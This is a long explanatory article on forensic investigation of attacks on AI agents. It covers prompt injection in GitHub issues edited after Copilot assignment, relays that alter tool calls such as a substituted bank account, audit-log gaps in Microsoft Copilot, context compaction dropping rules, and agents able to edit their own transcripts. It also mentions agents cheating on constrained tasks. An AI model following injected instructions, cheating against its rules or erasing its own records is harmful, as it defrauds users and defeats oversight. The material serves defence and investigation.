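The repository can't show whether the prompt did anything on customers' computers. AWS says a syntax error kept the malicious code from executing. Wiz's *CodeBreach* says it did execute on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Both may be describing the same failure at different points, if the extension started the assistant and the assistant's instructions then failed. Corey Quinn, an AWS commentator quoted in The Stack, points out that the prompt told the assistant to log its deletions in a temporary folder on the affected computer. If any deletions had happened, the best record of them would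 have been on customers' machines, where AWS would not normally see it.

### What GH Archive records and misses

GH Archive has saved GitHub's public activity in hourly files since February 2011. GitHub cut its own feed from 90 days of activity to 30 in January 2025 (*Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API, Atom feed*, 2024), so a month after an incident, an outside archive may be the only public source.

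The archive never receives activity in private repositories, and it misses some public activity as well. According to GitHub's documentation, the feed includes the text of new issues and comments but does not report later edits or deletions. An investigator can therefore recover the original text of a deleted issue. If the author later added malicious text and then removed it, the investigator can recover that version only if something else happened to the issue in between and the feed sent another copy.

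The feed does report when a branch or tag is deleted and by which account. Bargury's timeline includes no deletion event for the "stability" tag. If the archive captured one, it would resolve one of the open questions in the table above.

Until October 2025, GitHub's record of each push listed the commits and their messages. GitHub (2025) then removed these summaries and the number of commits to make the feed faster, but kept the identifiers of the latest commit before and after the push. It promised "no loss of data" because developers can request the details separately, but they can do so only while GitHub still has the commit and the repository is still public. The change also affects Brizinov's method, which treated a push with no commits as a sign that someone had moved a branch back to hide a mistake. Investigators can still use the two identifiers to request both commits and check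 whether the later one builds on the earlier one. If it doesn't, the push removed something from the branch.

The archive has also lost events that the feed did report. In *Missing events*, lukaszgryglicki (2023) told the project that the archive lacked a pull request, an issue and several comments by one user, although it had other activity by the same person. Another contributor suggested a likely cause in 2024. GitHub publishes up to 300 recent events on three pages, but the archive's software read only the first page of 100, and more than 100 events often arrived in a busy second. An attacker could not rely on these gaps to hide an event, but they weaken any conclusion from a search with no results, including Bargury's search for the June pull request.

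Whole hours and months are also missing. In *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?*, Mockus (2026) tried to distinguish commits that projects had erased from commits that nobody had collected. He compared 1.1 billion commits mentioned in GH Archive with World of Code, a research collection that never deletes commits. World of Code had 53% of them. Mockus concludes that projects had rewritten about 6% out of their histories and that World of Code may never have fetched the other 40%.

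The 6% figure is doubtful. Mockus looks at consecutive pushes to the same branch. If one push ends at commit B and the next does not start from B, the study counts a force push. But GitHub defines the starting point as the latest commit on the branch before the push, so a force push would start from B too. A push missing from the archive would break the sequence. Mockus allows for known archive outages, which account for 440,594 of the 167 million apparent force pushes, but single lost events would be much harder to spot. Some of the commits that Mockus classes as erased may therefore only appear erased because the archive has gaps. An investigator who finds a broken sequence should consider whether records are missing before accusing anyone of rewriting history.

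### When the agent reads something the maintainer never saw

In May 2025 GitHub released a Copilot coding agent that works on an issue when a maintainer (someone who runs the project) assigns it. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, the security researcher Adnan Khan found that an issue's author could change the text in the seconds between the assignment and the agent's first reading, adding an instruction to the harmless request the maintainer had approved. The maintainer could not have caught the instruction by checking the raw text before assigning the issue, because it had not been added yet.

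The maintainer and the agent saw different text because they read the request at different times. Text that the page doesn't display could produce the same difference. Copilot at first also followed instructions in image descriptions, which GitHub's pages don't show to most readers. Deletion only served to hide the change afterwards. Khan describes how the author could restore the original wording and delete the revision in between, so the maintainer would later find the same harmless request they had approved.

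The cover-up may have been incomplete. If GitHub keeps an edit history for issue text as it does for comments, that history would still show who edited the issue and when, and an edit seconds after an assignment should look suspicious. Copilot's code would also contain something that was not in the visible request. GH Archive would be less help, because the feed does not include edits and its record of the assignment would probably contain the harmless version. An investigator would need a copy of what the agent received to see the instruction itself.

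GitHub has fixed the attack Khan published. In May 2025 it stopped outsiders from triggering code that Copilot had written, and in July it closed the gap between assignment and reading. It has also dealt with the image descriptions. GitHub does not regard prompt injection alone as a vulnerability, so maintainers still have to check what they assign. Khan reported a second, related problem on 22 May 2025 and found it still present on 2 December. Khan is withholding the details until GitHub fixes it, so maintainers cannot check whether it has affected them.

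## Relays that alter messages between agent and model

Khan's attack on Copilot worked because the maintainer and the agent read the same request at different times. A relay between an agent and a model provider can create a similar mismatch without anyone editing a page, by changing the model's reply before it reaches the agent. The harness records the altered reply as if it had come from the model, so the attacker has nothing to delete afterwards.

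### Two encrypted connections with a reader between them

Developers use relays, which researchers often call routers, to save money, reach many models with one key or get around regional restrictions. They enter the relay's address in the agent's settings in place of the provider's. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent then opens an encrypted connection to the relay, which decrypts the request and opens a separate encrypted connection to the provider. Encryption protects both connections from outsiders, but the relay can read and change every prompt, tool result and reply.

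A relay can alter messages between an agent and its model without breaking the encryption or forging a certificate, as an outsider would have to. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* that users agree to let a relay read their traffic, but not to let it change what the agent does. Today's agents do not enforce that distinction.

A message may pass through several relays in a row. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access to a model from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller's traffic goes through an aggregator and then through OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, before it reaches the company that runs the model. The developer chose only the reseller and cannot see the rest.

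Luo and colleagues found that 23 of the 25 popular applications they checked accept the user's own key or a custom address. This shows how many agents could use a relay, but it does not establish their claim that roughly 88% of mainstream agents use a set-up of this kind.

### Comparing the provider's record with the transcript

Suppose a colleague asks the purchasing agent to change a supplier's bank account to one ending in 4471. This time the request is genuine and nobody has planted an instruction in the channel, but the company's malicious relay substitutes an account ending in 9032.

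| Step | Model provider's record | Agent's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Change the account to 4471 | Change the account to 4471 |
| Text of the reply | "Updating the supplier's details now" | "Updating the supplier's details now" |
| Tool call in the reply | Set the account to 4471 | Set the account to 9032 |
| Tool result, sent with the next request | Account 4471 saved, if the relay changes the number back | Account 9032 saved |

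The provider's copy of the tool call has 4471, the number the model produced, and nothing in that record looks wrong. In the transcript, the colleague asks for one account and the agent enters another. An investigator with only the transcript would probably conclude that the model had miscopied the number. Comparing the two records shows that something between the provider and the agent changed the tool call. For this reason, the experiments in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguish between what the provider produced, what the relay delivered and what the agent did.

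The last row of the table shows another way investigators could detect the alteration, using only the provider's record. The harness sends the tool calls it has received back to the model with each new request. Unless the relay restores the original number every time, the provider's record will show 4471 in the model's reply but 9032 in the copy of that reply sent with the next request.

Investigators should compare requests as well as replies, because a relay can add an instruction to a request, and the model may then produce the harmful tool call itself. The replies in the two records then match, and only the requests differ.

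Obtaining the provider's record may be the hardest part. Many relays forward requests through their own accounts, so the provider's customer is the relay's operator, not the company that owns the agent. The provider may also have kept only billing data. If several relays handled the request, a mismatch shows that one of them changed it but not which. Relays also reorder fields and convert formats for innocent reasons, so investigators should compare the tool calls and their arguments instead of looking for identical files.

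Protecting the transcript against later changes does not help here. Even an append-only log would faithfully preserve the wrong account number.

### What tests of real relays found

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 relays they had bought and 400 free ones they had collected from public communities. One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen relays touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

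*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, which draws on the full study, says the researchers ran a coding agent through each relay in a sandbox and executed every tool call it returned. They counted a relay as malicious only if it had changed a tool call into a command or software package under an attacker's control, and a credential as touched if someone used it after it had passed through the relay. All 17 relays that met the credential criterion were free, and the wallet held less than $50.

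These numbers are weak evidence about relays in general. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) calls the collection a convenience sample from the part of the market most likely to cause trouble, and the collection includes no relays that companies run for themselves. The paid group has only 28 relays. Even if they were a random sample, one malicious relay among them would be compatible with a true share anywhere from well under 1% to about 18%. When traffic passes through several relays, the one under test may not be the one that misused a credential.

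The study could also have missed some malicious relays. One of the nine behaved normally for its first 50 requests, and another altered replies only when an agent was working without human approval on projects written in Rust or Go. Unaltered replies to a few harmless test requests are therefore weak evidence that a relay is safe.

A relay that only copies a password does not alter any messages, so the provider's record and the transcript would still match. Planted credentials reveal this kind of theft when someone uses them.

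People may also depend on relays they never chose. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected relays as decoys, and other operators sent traffic through them. The decoys handled 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and in 401 of them the agent ran commands without asking anyone.

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no injection of malicious code in 3,332 replies. This is compatible with the earlier study's result, because Wu and colleagues chose services with an English interface and ordinary payment methods, and they sent single requests without running an agent, which would not have set off a trigger that depends on an agent's session. They warn against pooling their rates with those from the earlier study.

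Four of the 20 relays returned tool calls when the request had forbidden them, though none did so when the researchers repeated the test. Such a call in a transcript is worth investigating, but it does not prove that the relay wrote it. The relay may have removed the restriction before forwarding the request, and the model, having never received the restriction, may have made the call itself.

### Insecure code that passes its tests

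To measure what a dishonest relay could do to software, Luo and colleagues had five models fix real bugs in Django, a widely used framework for building websites, while a relay they controlled replaced part of each fix with an insecure version. They then ran the project's public tests, which check whether the code works, and a hidden check for the security flaw. They repeated the experiment with 100 problems per model from APPS, a collection of programming exercises.

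| | Django, honest relay | Django, altered | APPS, honest relay | APPS, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the public tests | 58.1% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Failed the hidden security check | 10.5% | 69.0% | 0% | 99.7% of solutions that passed the public tests |

The Django result comes from 60 instances, covering 12 bugs with five models each. The researchers started with 18 bugs and kept those where the insecure change could be made reliably, so the result does not show how many ordinary bug fixes a relay could sabotage. The 69.0% can't be a share of 60 instances. It matches 40 out of 58, and the study elsewhere uses 58 as the number of altered Django fixes.

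The paper's introduction describes the 69.0% as cases in which the public tests still passed. That can't be right, because only 51.7% of the altered fixes passed those tests. The share that both passed the tests and contained the flaw must be between 21% and 52%. The APPS figure counts only solutions that passed, so it does not have this problem. The altered solutions failed the security check on 72.6% of all APPS tasks.

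About one in ten of the Django runs that nobody had interfered with still failed the security check, so a reviewer who later finds the flaw can't tell from the code whether the model or the relay put it there.

### Can anyone detect the change later?

Luo and colleagues write that a relay's tampering with a model's reply "cannot be caught after the fact". They argue that the relay can have the same model reword the text around the altered part, so the reply reads like the model's own work and statistical tests find nothing unusual.

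Their results contradict the strong version of this claim. They tested whether a set of replies could have come from the same source as replies from the genuine model, with the false alarm rate set to 5%. If the altered replies had been indistinguishable from genuine ones, the test should have flagged about 5% of the runs with altered replies, but it flagged 54.2%. It flagged 90.0% of the runs in which the relay had altered the request instead.

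The test is still a weak tool for an investigation. It missed nearly half of the altered runs, and it needs genuine replies for comparison. It can show that a service behaves differently from the official model, but not which tool call someone changed. The difference may also have a more ordinary cause, such as a relay substituting a cheaper model. Wu and colleagues used their own test, based on factual questions, and flagged nine of their 20 relays in the first round, but they did not confirm malicious code in any reply.

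Token counts, which measure how much text a model has processed, are another possible clue. Rewording a message takes an extra model call and, according to Luo and colleagues, roughly doubles token usage for that turn. If the relay made this call through the same provider account, the provider's record might contain the altered draft. But the agent's owner usually sees only the count the relay reports. Wu and colleagues found five relays that reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests, and they could not tell why. Unexpectedly high counts are therefore too common to be evidence of tampering.

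Detectors that examined the code itself missed most of the alterations. The best one that Luo and colleagues tried caught 30% of the altered APPS solutions and 9% of the altered Django fixes. It looked for text to which a language model assigned low probability, and most of the insecure code looked ordinary.

A more defensible claim is that nobody can reliably detect the change from the agent's side alone. If the provider kept the original reply and will hand it over, an investigator can find the change by comparing the tool call in that reply with the one the agent received.

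### Signing the tool calls

Luo and colleagues propose a system called sign-c that would make the provider's log unnecessary for this comparison. The provider attaches a digital signature to each reply, which the agent's side can check but the relay cannot forge. Email already has a similar system, DKIM, which lets a receiving server check that a message's signed parts have not changed on the way. Sign-c adds a gateway at the provider's end and a small program, called a shim, beside the agent. They work as follows:

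1. The gateway reduces the model's reply to the parts that determine what the agent will do. These are the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the finish reason, a label for why the model stopped.
2. It puts these parts into a standard form, so that a relay can reorder fields or change spacing without affecting the result.
3. It hashes the standard form, and also hashes the request that led to the reply.
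4. It combines the two hashes with the session and turn numbers and signs the combination with a private key.
5. The shim repeats the reduction and hashing on what it received. It passes the tool calls to the agent only if the signature is valid and every value matches.

In the paper's notation, the gateway signs *b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(*κ*(*q*)), *H*(*κ*(*c*))⟩. Here *s* is the session, *t* the turn, *q* the request and *c* the part of the reply that the agent acts on. *κ* puts data into the standard form and *H* hashes it. In the purchasing example, changing 4471 to 9032 would change *κ*(*c*) and therefore its hash, so the shim would reject the reply. The session and turn numbers stop a relay from reusing an old, validly signed reply, such as last month's approved payment.

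A relay could remove the signature, so the shim has to be configured in advance to expect signed replies from the provider and to treat a missing signature as a failure. It also has to get the provider's public key from a source the relay does not control, or the relay could supply its own key.

In the tests, sign-c rejected every altered reply, including all 353 from APPS and all 58 from Django. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to calls that took about 17.8 seconds, an increase of 0.0167%. It rejected none of 694 unaltered replies, which is compatible with an actual false-rejection rate of up to about 0.4%. The researchers tested it only against reordered fields and changed spacing, not against relays that reassemble streamed replies or convert between providers' formats, so false rejections could be more common in practice.

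The main obstacle is that providers have to take part. Luo and colleagues ran the signing gateway themselves, on a widely used open-source relay, so their tests show that the method works but not that any provider will adopt it.

Sign-c also leaves ordinary text unsigned. If an employee asks whether a supplier's new bank details look genuine, a relay could change the model's "no" to "yes" and the signature would still be valid. Sign-c also does not protect against an intruder on the agent's machine, who could change a tool call after the shim has checked it, or against someone who has stolen the provider's signing key. If a planted message causes the model to request a payment to the wrong account, the signature will still be valid because the request came from the model.

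Luo and colleagues designed sign-c to stop altered replies before the agent acts on them, but its signatures could also serve as evidence. If the harness saved each signature with the request and reply it covers, an investigator could check the tool calls months later without the provider's help. The shim should also save the replies it rejects, since they would be the best evidence that a relay had interfered.

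### Signing the whole reply, or sealing the relay

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signature over the entire reply, including the text, so it would catch the change from "no" to "yes". When a reply arrives in pieces, AEX links their hashes in order, so the client can detect a missing, altered or rearranged piece. It also links the reply to the request, although the client can leave out some fields of the request.

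A signature over a reply's exact bytes makes clients reject honest traffic, because relays routinely reformat replies. Luo and colleagues raise this objection to signing whole replies, but AEX also uses a standard form that tolerates reordered fields and different spacing. It does not tolerate added fields or regrouped pieces of a streamed reply. A relay that makes such changes must sign a receipt for them, and the client must already trust that relay.

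AEX therefore covers more of the reply than sign-c but depends more on the relay's cooperation. A receipt shows that a trusted relay changed something but, as Guan acknowledges, not that the change was reasonable. If the client trusts a dishonest relay, an altered account number could arrive with a valid receipt. There is also less evidence that AEX works in practice. Guan's prototype passed 60 automated tests, but these used a simulated provider instead of a real model.

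Xie and colleagues' system, AEGIS, needs no help from the provider. It moves the part of the relay that handles readable text into an enclave, an area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The agent's side checks a hardware-signed fingerprint of the enclave's code before sending anything. AEGIS blocked all the kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues had described, including the theft of credentials from the traffic, and added about six milliseconds per request. But the relay's operator has to install it, and a dishonest operator has no reason to do so unless customers insist.

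### Who signs replies now

Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls in April 2026, and none appears to have started since. In August, *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register* (Flores, 2026), a proposal for an internet standard, still described model replies as carrying no proof of which model produced them. One difficulty is that providers would bear the cost of signing, while much of the benefit would go to people who chose to use a relay. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that a workable defence has to suit the incentives of users, relays and providers, and proposes introducing protections in stages that each bring some immediate benefit.

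Some smaller services do provide signatures. Phala issues signed receipts with hashes of the request and reply, but its documentation warns that ordinary client software does not check them. The hashes cover exact bytes, so if a relay between Phala and the agent reformatted a reply, the reply would no longer match its hash.

According to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, every reply from the company's EigenAI service carries a signature over the network number, model name, prompt and output, joined without separators. Someone could move the last sentence of the prompt to the beginning of the output without changing the signed text, so the signature alone does not show which words came from the user and which from the model.

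NanoGPT reports that in its own tests, receipts from a service called RedPill were gone within a day, and it advises customers to save each one as soon as the reply ends. A company that waits until it suspects an attack may find that the receipt proving what the model generated has expired.

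## Audit logs that leave out what an agent read or did

A log can be inadequate for an investigation even if nobody has tampered with it. Suppose the purchasing agent reads the intruder's instruction at 10:03 and the company checks its logs a week later. The logs may be of little use for any of four reasons.

| What went wrong | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|
| The software never recorded the event | No entry for 10:03 |
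| The log holds only metadata | An entry with the message's number but not its text |
| Software shortened or summarised the text | "Supplier's bank details have changed", with no mention of who asked |
| The agent or an intruder could control the software that wrote the log | An entry that looks complete but may be false |

### File summaries missing from Copilot's log

When Microsoft 365 Copilot summarises a company file for an employee, it should add an entry listing that file to the unified audit log, which collects events from across Microsoft 365. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that the log left out some files. Korman explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that if a user asked for a summary that did not link to the file, Copilot still wrote the summary, but the log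 did not show that Copilot had read the file.

Korman describes the log as empty, whereas heise's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry in the log. If heise is right, an investigator could have seen that the employee had used Copilot at that time, but not which file Copilot had read. Copilot's behaviour suggests, but doesn't prove, that it was logging the files it linked to instead of the files it opened.

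Copilot opens only files that the user already has permission to read, so the flaw gave nobody new access. It would mainly have helped insiders, such as an employee collecting documents before leaving for a competitor. Log entries could also go missing by accident. Korman came across the flaw while trying to generate log entries to test one of Pistachio's products, so other companies' logs probably have unintended gaps.

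Michael Bargury of Zenity, who also pieced together the Amazon Q timeline, had already disclosed the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*. The gap therefore lasted at least a year.

Copilot's behaviour had already changed by 10 July 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix on 17 August. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a later test in which Copilot again summarised a file without linking to it, and this time the log listed the file. This single test shows that the original request no longer leaves the file out of the log, but it doesn't show that the log is complete.

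### No CVE and no customer notice

Security teams track software flaws through CVEs, numbered entries in a public catalogue. Microsoft told Korman that it issues a CVE when customers must act to stay protected, and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. When Korman objected that this was not Microsoft's published policy, the company added that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that this second reason matches the policy but disagrees with the policy. On 14 August Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers about the flaw.

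The fix did not add the missing entries to older logs, though Microsoft was right that customers had nothing to install. A company may already have relied on those logs to rule out a leak. Korman gives the example of organisations that may need to show who opened a patient's file under HIPAA, the US law on health records.

Microsoft stores the text of Copilot conversations separately from the audit log. If it had told customers about the problem, those that had kept both could also have looked for summaries of files that the log did not list. It is probably too late to do this now. According to *Control 3.1*, a third-party guide that cites Microsoft's documentation, the audit log keeps entries for Copilot conversations for 180 days by default, so the last entries from before the fix would have expired in mid-February 2026.

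The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes no specific case of harm. This is only weak evidence that no harm occurred, because a company would normally use the audit log to discover it.

### Missing events in Copilot Studio

Investigators also need to know who changed an agent's settings. Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative events logged for Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom agents. In Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), Katie Knowles compared that list with what the log recorded. She created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. After 30 minutes the log contained only two kinds of entry, one for the agent's creation and one for calls to a programming interface. Nothing more appeared within 24 hours, the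 time Datadog allowed for delayed entries, so four documented events were missing from the log.

| Missing event | Why an investigator would want it | After the fix in October 2025 | In later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to authentication | Someone may have opened the agent to anonymous users | Logged | Logged only sometimes, or not at all |
| Change to App Insights settings | Someone may have turned off the recording of conversations | Logged | Logged only sometimes, or not at all |
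| Sharing the agent | Other employees may have gained access | Logged | No problem reported |
| Publishing the agent | This puts changes into effect | Logged | No problem reported |

Datadog reported the gaps on 2 September 2025, and Microsoft reproduced them and rated them "important". Datadog also reported a fifth event, but Microsoft replied that the logging was working as intended and corrected the documentation. In November Datadog found that two of the repaired events had stopped appearing reliably. Microsoft prepared another fix, but in March 2026 its engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

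These two missing events would probably matter most to an investigator. App Insights, a monitoring service, can record an agent's conversations, but anyone with the Editor role for the agent could turn that recording off. The unified audit log records a conversation only when the user has signed in. Someone could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous users and taken data from it without leaving a record of the change or the conversation. Datadog describes this as a possible attack and reports no real case.

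Datadog suggests searching the log for these two events. An entry would be good evidence that somebody changed the setting, but a search with no results would be weak evidence that nobody did. Microsoft now lists the App Insights event under a shorter name than the one in Datadog's search, so investigators should search for both. For the period before the fix, they can use sign-in records to find out who used Copilot Studio, but not what that person changed.

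Some events are missing because Microsoft never intended to log them. Its documentation says that Copilot Studio excludes some channels from logging, but that page does not name them. An undated Microsoft training page says the log does not cover Copilot in Teams when meeting transcripts are off. A notice from Microsoft (2025) shows that the log began recording the management of Copilot agents in the Microsoft 365 admin centre only in late October of that year. Before treating a missing entry as suspicious, investigators should check whether the service was logging that kind of event at the time.

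### Why the audit log has no prompts

Even a complete audit entry does not show what the user and Copilot wrote. According to Microsoft, an entry includes the user, the time, the application, the files, emails or messages that Copilot opened, and an identifier for each prompt and reply. It can also flag a resource in which Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection. An investigator might therefore learn that a Teams message contained an injection but be unable to read the message, especially if the sender has since deleted it.

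In *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Soto gives two reasons for leaving the text of prompts out of the audit log. Prompts often contain private or confidential information, which every administrator with access to the log could otherwise read. If the log included prompts, an attacker who took over an administrator's account would also get a large collection of company secrets. Microsoft's audit log likewise omits the subject lines and bodies of emails.

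These are good reasons to store the text elsewhere, but an investigator then needs two sets of records with different permissions and retention periods. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros (2024) found prompts and replies in compliance records, which Microsoft stores as items in a mailbox folder. The text of some replies was encoded in base64, which turns readable text into a string of letters and digits, and one of Microsoft's viewers could not display it. Unless Microsoft has since changed this, an investigator who searches for a supplier's name might miss a reply that contains it.

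| What the investigator needs | Where to look | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who used Copilot, when, and what it opened | Unified audit log | Entries more than 180 days old, unless the company extended the period |
| Prompts and replies | Microsoft's legal discovery tool, or its AI security tool, DSPM for AI | All of the text, if the company set its retention to zero days |
| Text that Copilot read | The service that holds each file, email or message | Anything that someone has since edited or deleted |
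| The device | Sign-in records | The audit entry does not identify the device |
| Conversations with a custom agent | Copilot Studio's transcripts and App Insights | Conversations in App Insights from periods when recording was off |

A company that copies only the audit log to its security monitoring system has just the data described in the first row of this table. It should request the conversation text early in an investigation, since that text may be deleted before the audit entry that refers to it.

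### Summaries that replace the original text

An agent that works for hours can produce more text than its model can take in at once. The harness then has a model summarise the history, discards the old context and continues from the summary. Developers call this context compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI among the agents that mostly rely on it. Harnesses typically start compaction when the context is 90–95% full.

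*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes compaction as starting when the length of an agent's history reaches a set fraction of the model's limit. The harness then replaces the history with a shorter version. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary, so an investigator who has only the summary cannot work out which history it came from. "Supplier's bank details have changed" could summarise a genuine notice from the supplier or the intruder's message. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) also warns that prose summaries erase the provenance of earlier steps.

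Compaction removes text from the context, but the harness may still have it on disk. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's transcript marks where compaction took place, and they advise investigators to look for these entries in long sessions. A copy from a relay or model provider can be less helpful if it covers only the end of a session. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that after compaction the agent sends only the compacted context, so an investigator would need an earlier request to read the original message.

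Compaction can also make an agent look compromised when it has only lost one of its rules. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first compaction summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the harness included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better.

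The study also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary omitted 19% of them, or 24.5% when a second model checked the results. The summaries omitted 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

Suppose an employee tells the purchasing agent early in a conversation never to change bank details without a phone call, and hours later the agent changes them without one. An investigator should check whether the rule was still in the context. The harness in these experiments restored its standing instructions after each compaction, so a rule in those instructions would have survived. Even if the rule was missing, that might not be why the agent broke it. In the program-building experiment, agents that cheated started before the first compaction.

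Some compacted histories are unreadable. OpenAI offers developers a compaction service that returns an encrypted item not meant for people to interpret, and xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar one. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the service keeps the user's messages word for word but replaces tool calls and tool results with the encrypted item. An instruction hidden in a web page or file reaches the model as a tool result, so investigators cannot read it if the harness saves only the compacted version.

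Records of a model's reasoning may be summaries too. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the provider returns, but the providers of Claude and Gemini return only a summary. OpenClaw's transcript can therefore contain everything OpenClaw received and still omit most of the model's reasoning.

### Transcripts that the agent's own account can edit

Coding agents usually save a much fuller record on the user's computer than Microsoft puts in its audit log. Below are the documented defaults for two widely used agents, Claude Code and Codex. The Claude Code details come from Anthropic, as of November 2026. The Codex details come from OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, as of May 2026, and Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (2026).

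| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What the transcript holds | The conversation, including file contents and command output that pass through tools; sometimes also the standing instructions and tool definitions | Prompts, replies, tool calls and the user's approval decisions |
| Where it is | Plain text files in the user's home folder | Structured text files in the user's home folder |
| How long it lasts | 30 days, but usually no age limit for sessions in the Claude Desktop or Cowork applications | No stated age limit; an optional size cap on the history file removes the oldest entries |
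| Can the user turn it off? | Yes | Yes |

Claude Code can save the standing instructions and tool definitions, so its transcript may be closer to the model's actual context than OpenClaw's is. Anthropic warns, however, that the transcripts are unencrypted and that "OS file permissions are the only protection". These permissions keep out other users of the computer but do not normally stop a program that runs under the user's own account, as the agent usually does. An agent that follows an injected instruction could therefore edit or delete the record of that instruction if its tools can write to the transcript folder.

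A sandbox that limits the agent to its project folder would prevent this, but not if an intruder has other software running under the same account. Claude Code also has a built-in command that deletes all the transcripts for a project, so files may be missing because of routine cleanup. Anthropic recommends a shorter retention period to users who worry about exposure, because any password that a tool reads ends up in the transcript.

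Each entry in an OpenClaw transcript has an identifier and refers to the entry before it, so a careless deletion can leave a broken reference. Someone who understands the format could repair the references, and the file itself would then contain no sign of the change.

Codex can also send a log to another machine, where the agent's account might not be able to alter it. OpenAI leaves this export off by default. When a company turns it on, the log contains only a snippet of each tool's output, and it records only the length of each prompt unless the company also chooses to include the text. Codex sends entries in batches, so a crash could lose the most recent ones. If the purchasing agent ran on Codex with the export on and the other settings unchanged, the local transcript would contain the intruder's whole message, but the intruder might be able to edit that file. The exported log would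 contain a snippet of the message at most.

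## Reconstructing an attack from the copies that remain

An investigator usually has to work from several partial copies of what an agent read and did. A sensible order is to:

1. Preserve whatever will disappear soonest.
2. Collect copies from systems that do not depend on one another.
3. Work out how far apart the systems' clocks are.
4. Match each of the agent's actions to the inputs it had received by then.
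5. Mark the gaps, so that nobody mistakes a missing record for evidence that nothing happened.

### Preserving evidence and collecting copies

Suppose a finance clerk at the purchasing company notices the supplier's new account number at 09:00 the next morning. If the agent runs on OpenClaw, its runtime logs from 10:04 will reach their 24-hour limit in about an hour, so the investigator should copy those first. The investigator should copy the memory files next, because the agent may rewrite them whenever it runs. The company should pause the agent and block payments to the new account straight away, but nobody should reinstall the machine or delete a false memory until the copies are made. If the investigator also hashes each file while copying it, anyone can check later that the copy has not changed.

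Two copies are independent if neither came from the other and no single intruder could have changed both. The transcript and the runtime logs are not independent, because someone who controls the agent's machine can edit both. The accounting system's log is a better check because it is on another machine. If the company uses a relay, the model provider's record is also worth requesting, since comparing it with the transcript could reveal an altered tool call. For public material, an outside archive such as GH Archive may have the only independent copy.

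### Aligning clocks and matching actions to inputs

Suppose the accounting system's clock had been three minutes slow. Its log would put the change at 10:01, a minute before the intruder posted the instruction, so the message would seem not to have caused it. The investigator can measure the difference between the clocks using other events that both systems recorded, such as a routine update that the transcript puts at 09:15 and the accounting log at 09:12. Using the disputed change would be circular, because it assumes that the entries in the transcript and the log describe the same event.

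The next step is to find where the agent got the account number it entered by searching everything it had received before the change, including the message, emails, standing instructions and old memory notes. The accounting system's confirmation will also contain the number, but it can't be the source because it came after the agent had acted. An exact search can miss a number that the attacker wrote with spaces or split between two messages.

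Gaps in the records need precise wording. "The provider kept no text" and "the provider's text shows nothing unusual" lead to very different conclusions, but someone summarizing in a hurry can easily turn the first into the second.

### What the purchasing company can conclude

Suppose the investigator finds the message in the transcript, the tool call in both the transcript and the runtime logs, and the change in the accounting log. No other input in the transcript or memory files contains the new account number. The messaging service kept no deleted text, and the provider has only a billing record.

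| Conclusion | How well supported | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account changed the supplier's bank details at 10:04 | Established | Two systems on separate machines recorded the same change |
| A message under the colleague's name gave the agent the new number at 10:03 | Established if nobody has altered the transcript | Only the transcript contains the text |
| Someone deleted the message | Likely | The transcript has the message's number, but the channel no longer shows that message |
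| The message prompted the change | Likely | It is the only known earlier input with the number, but nobody kept the exact context |
| The colleague wrote the message | Unsupported | The transcript shows which account posted it, not who was using the account |
| The agent changed no other supplier's details | Unsupported | Nobody has checked its other sessions yet |

More evidence could change several of these findings. If the messaging service kept a copy of the message, that copy would confirm the text without relying on the agent's machine. Records of how the colleague's account was used might help identify the intruder.

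### Correct answers that the evidence does not support

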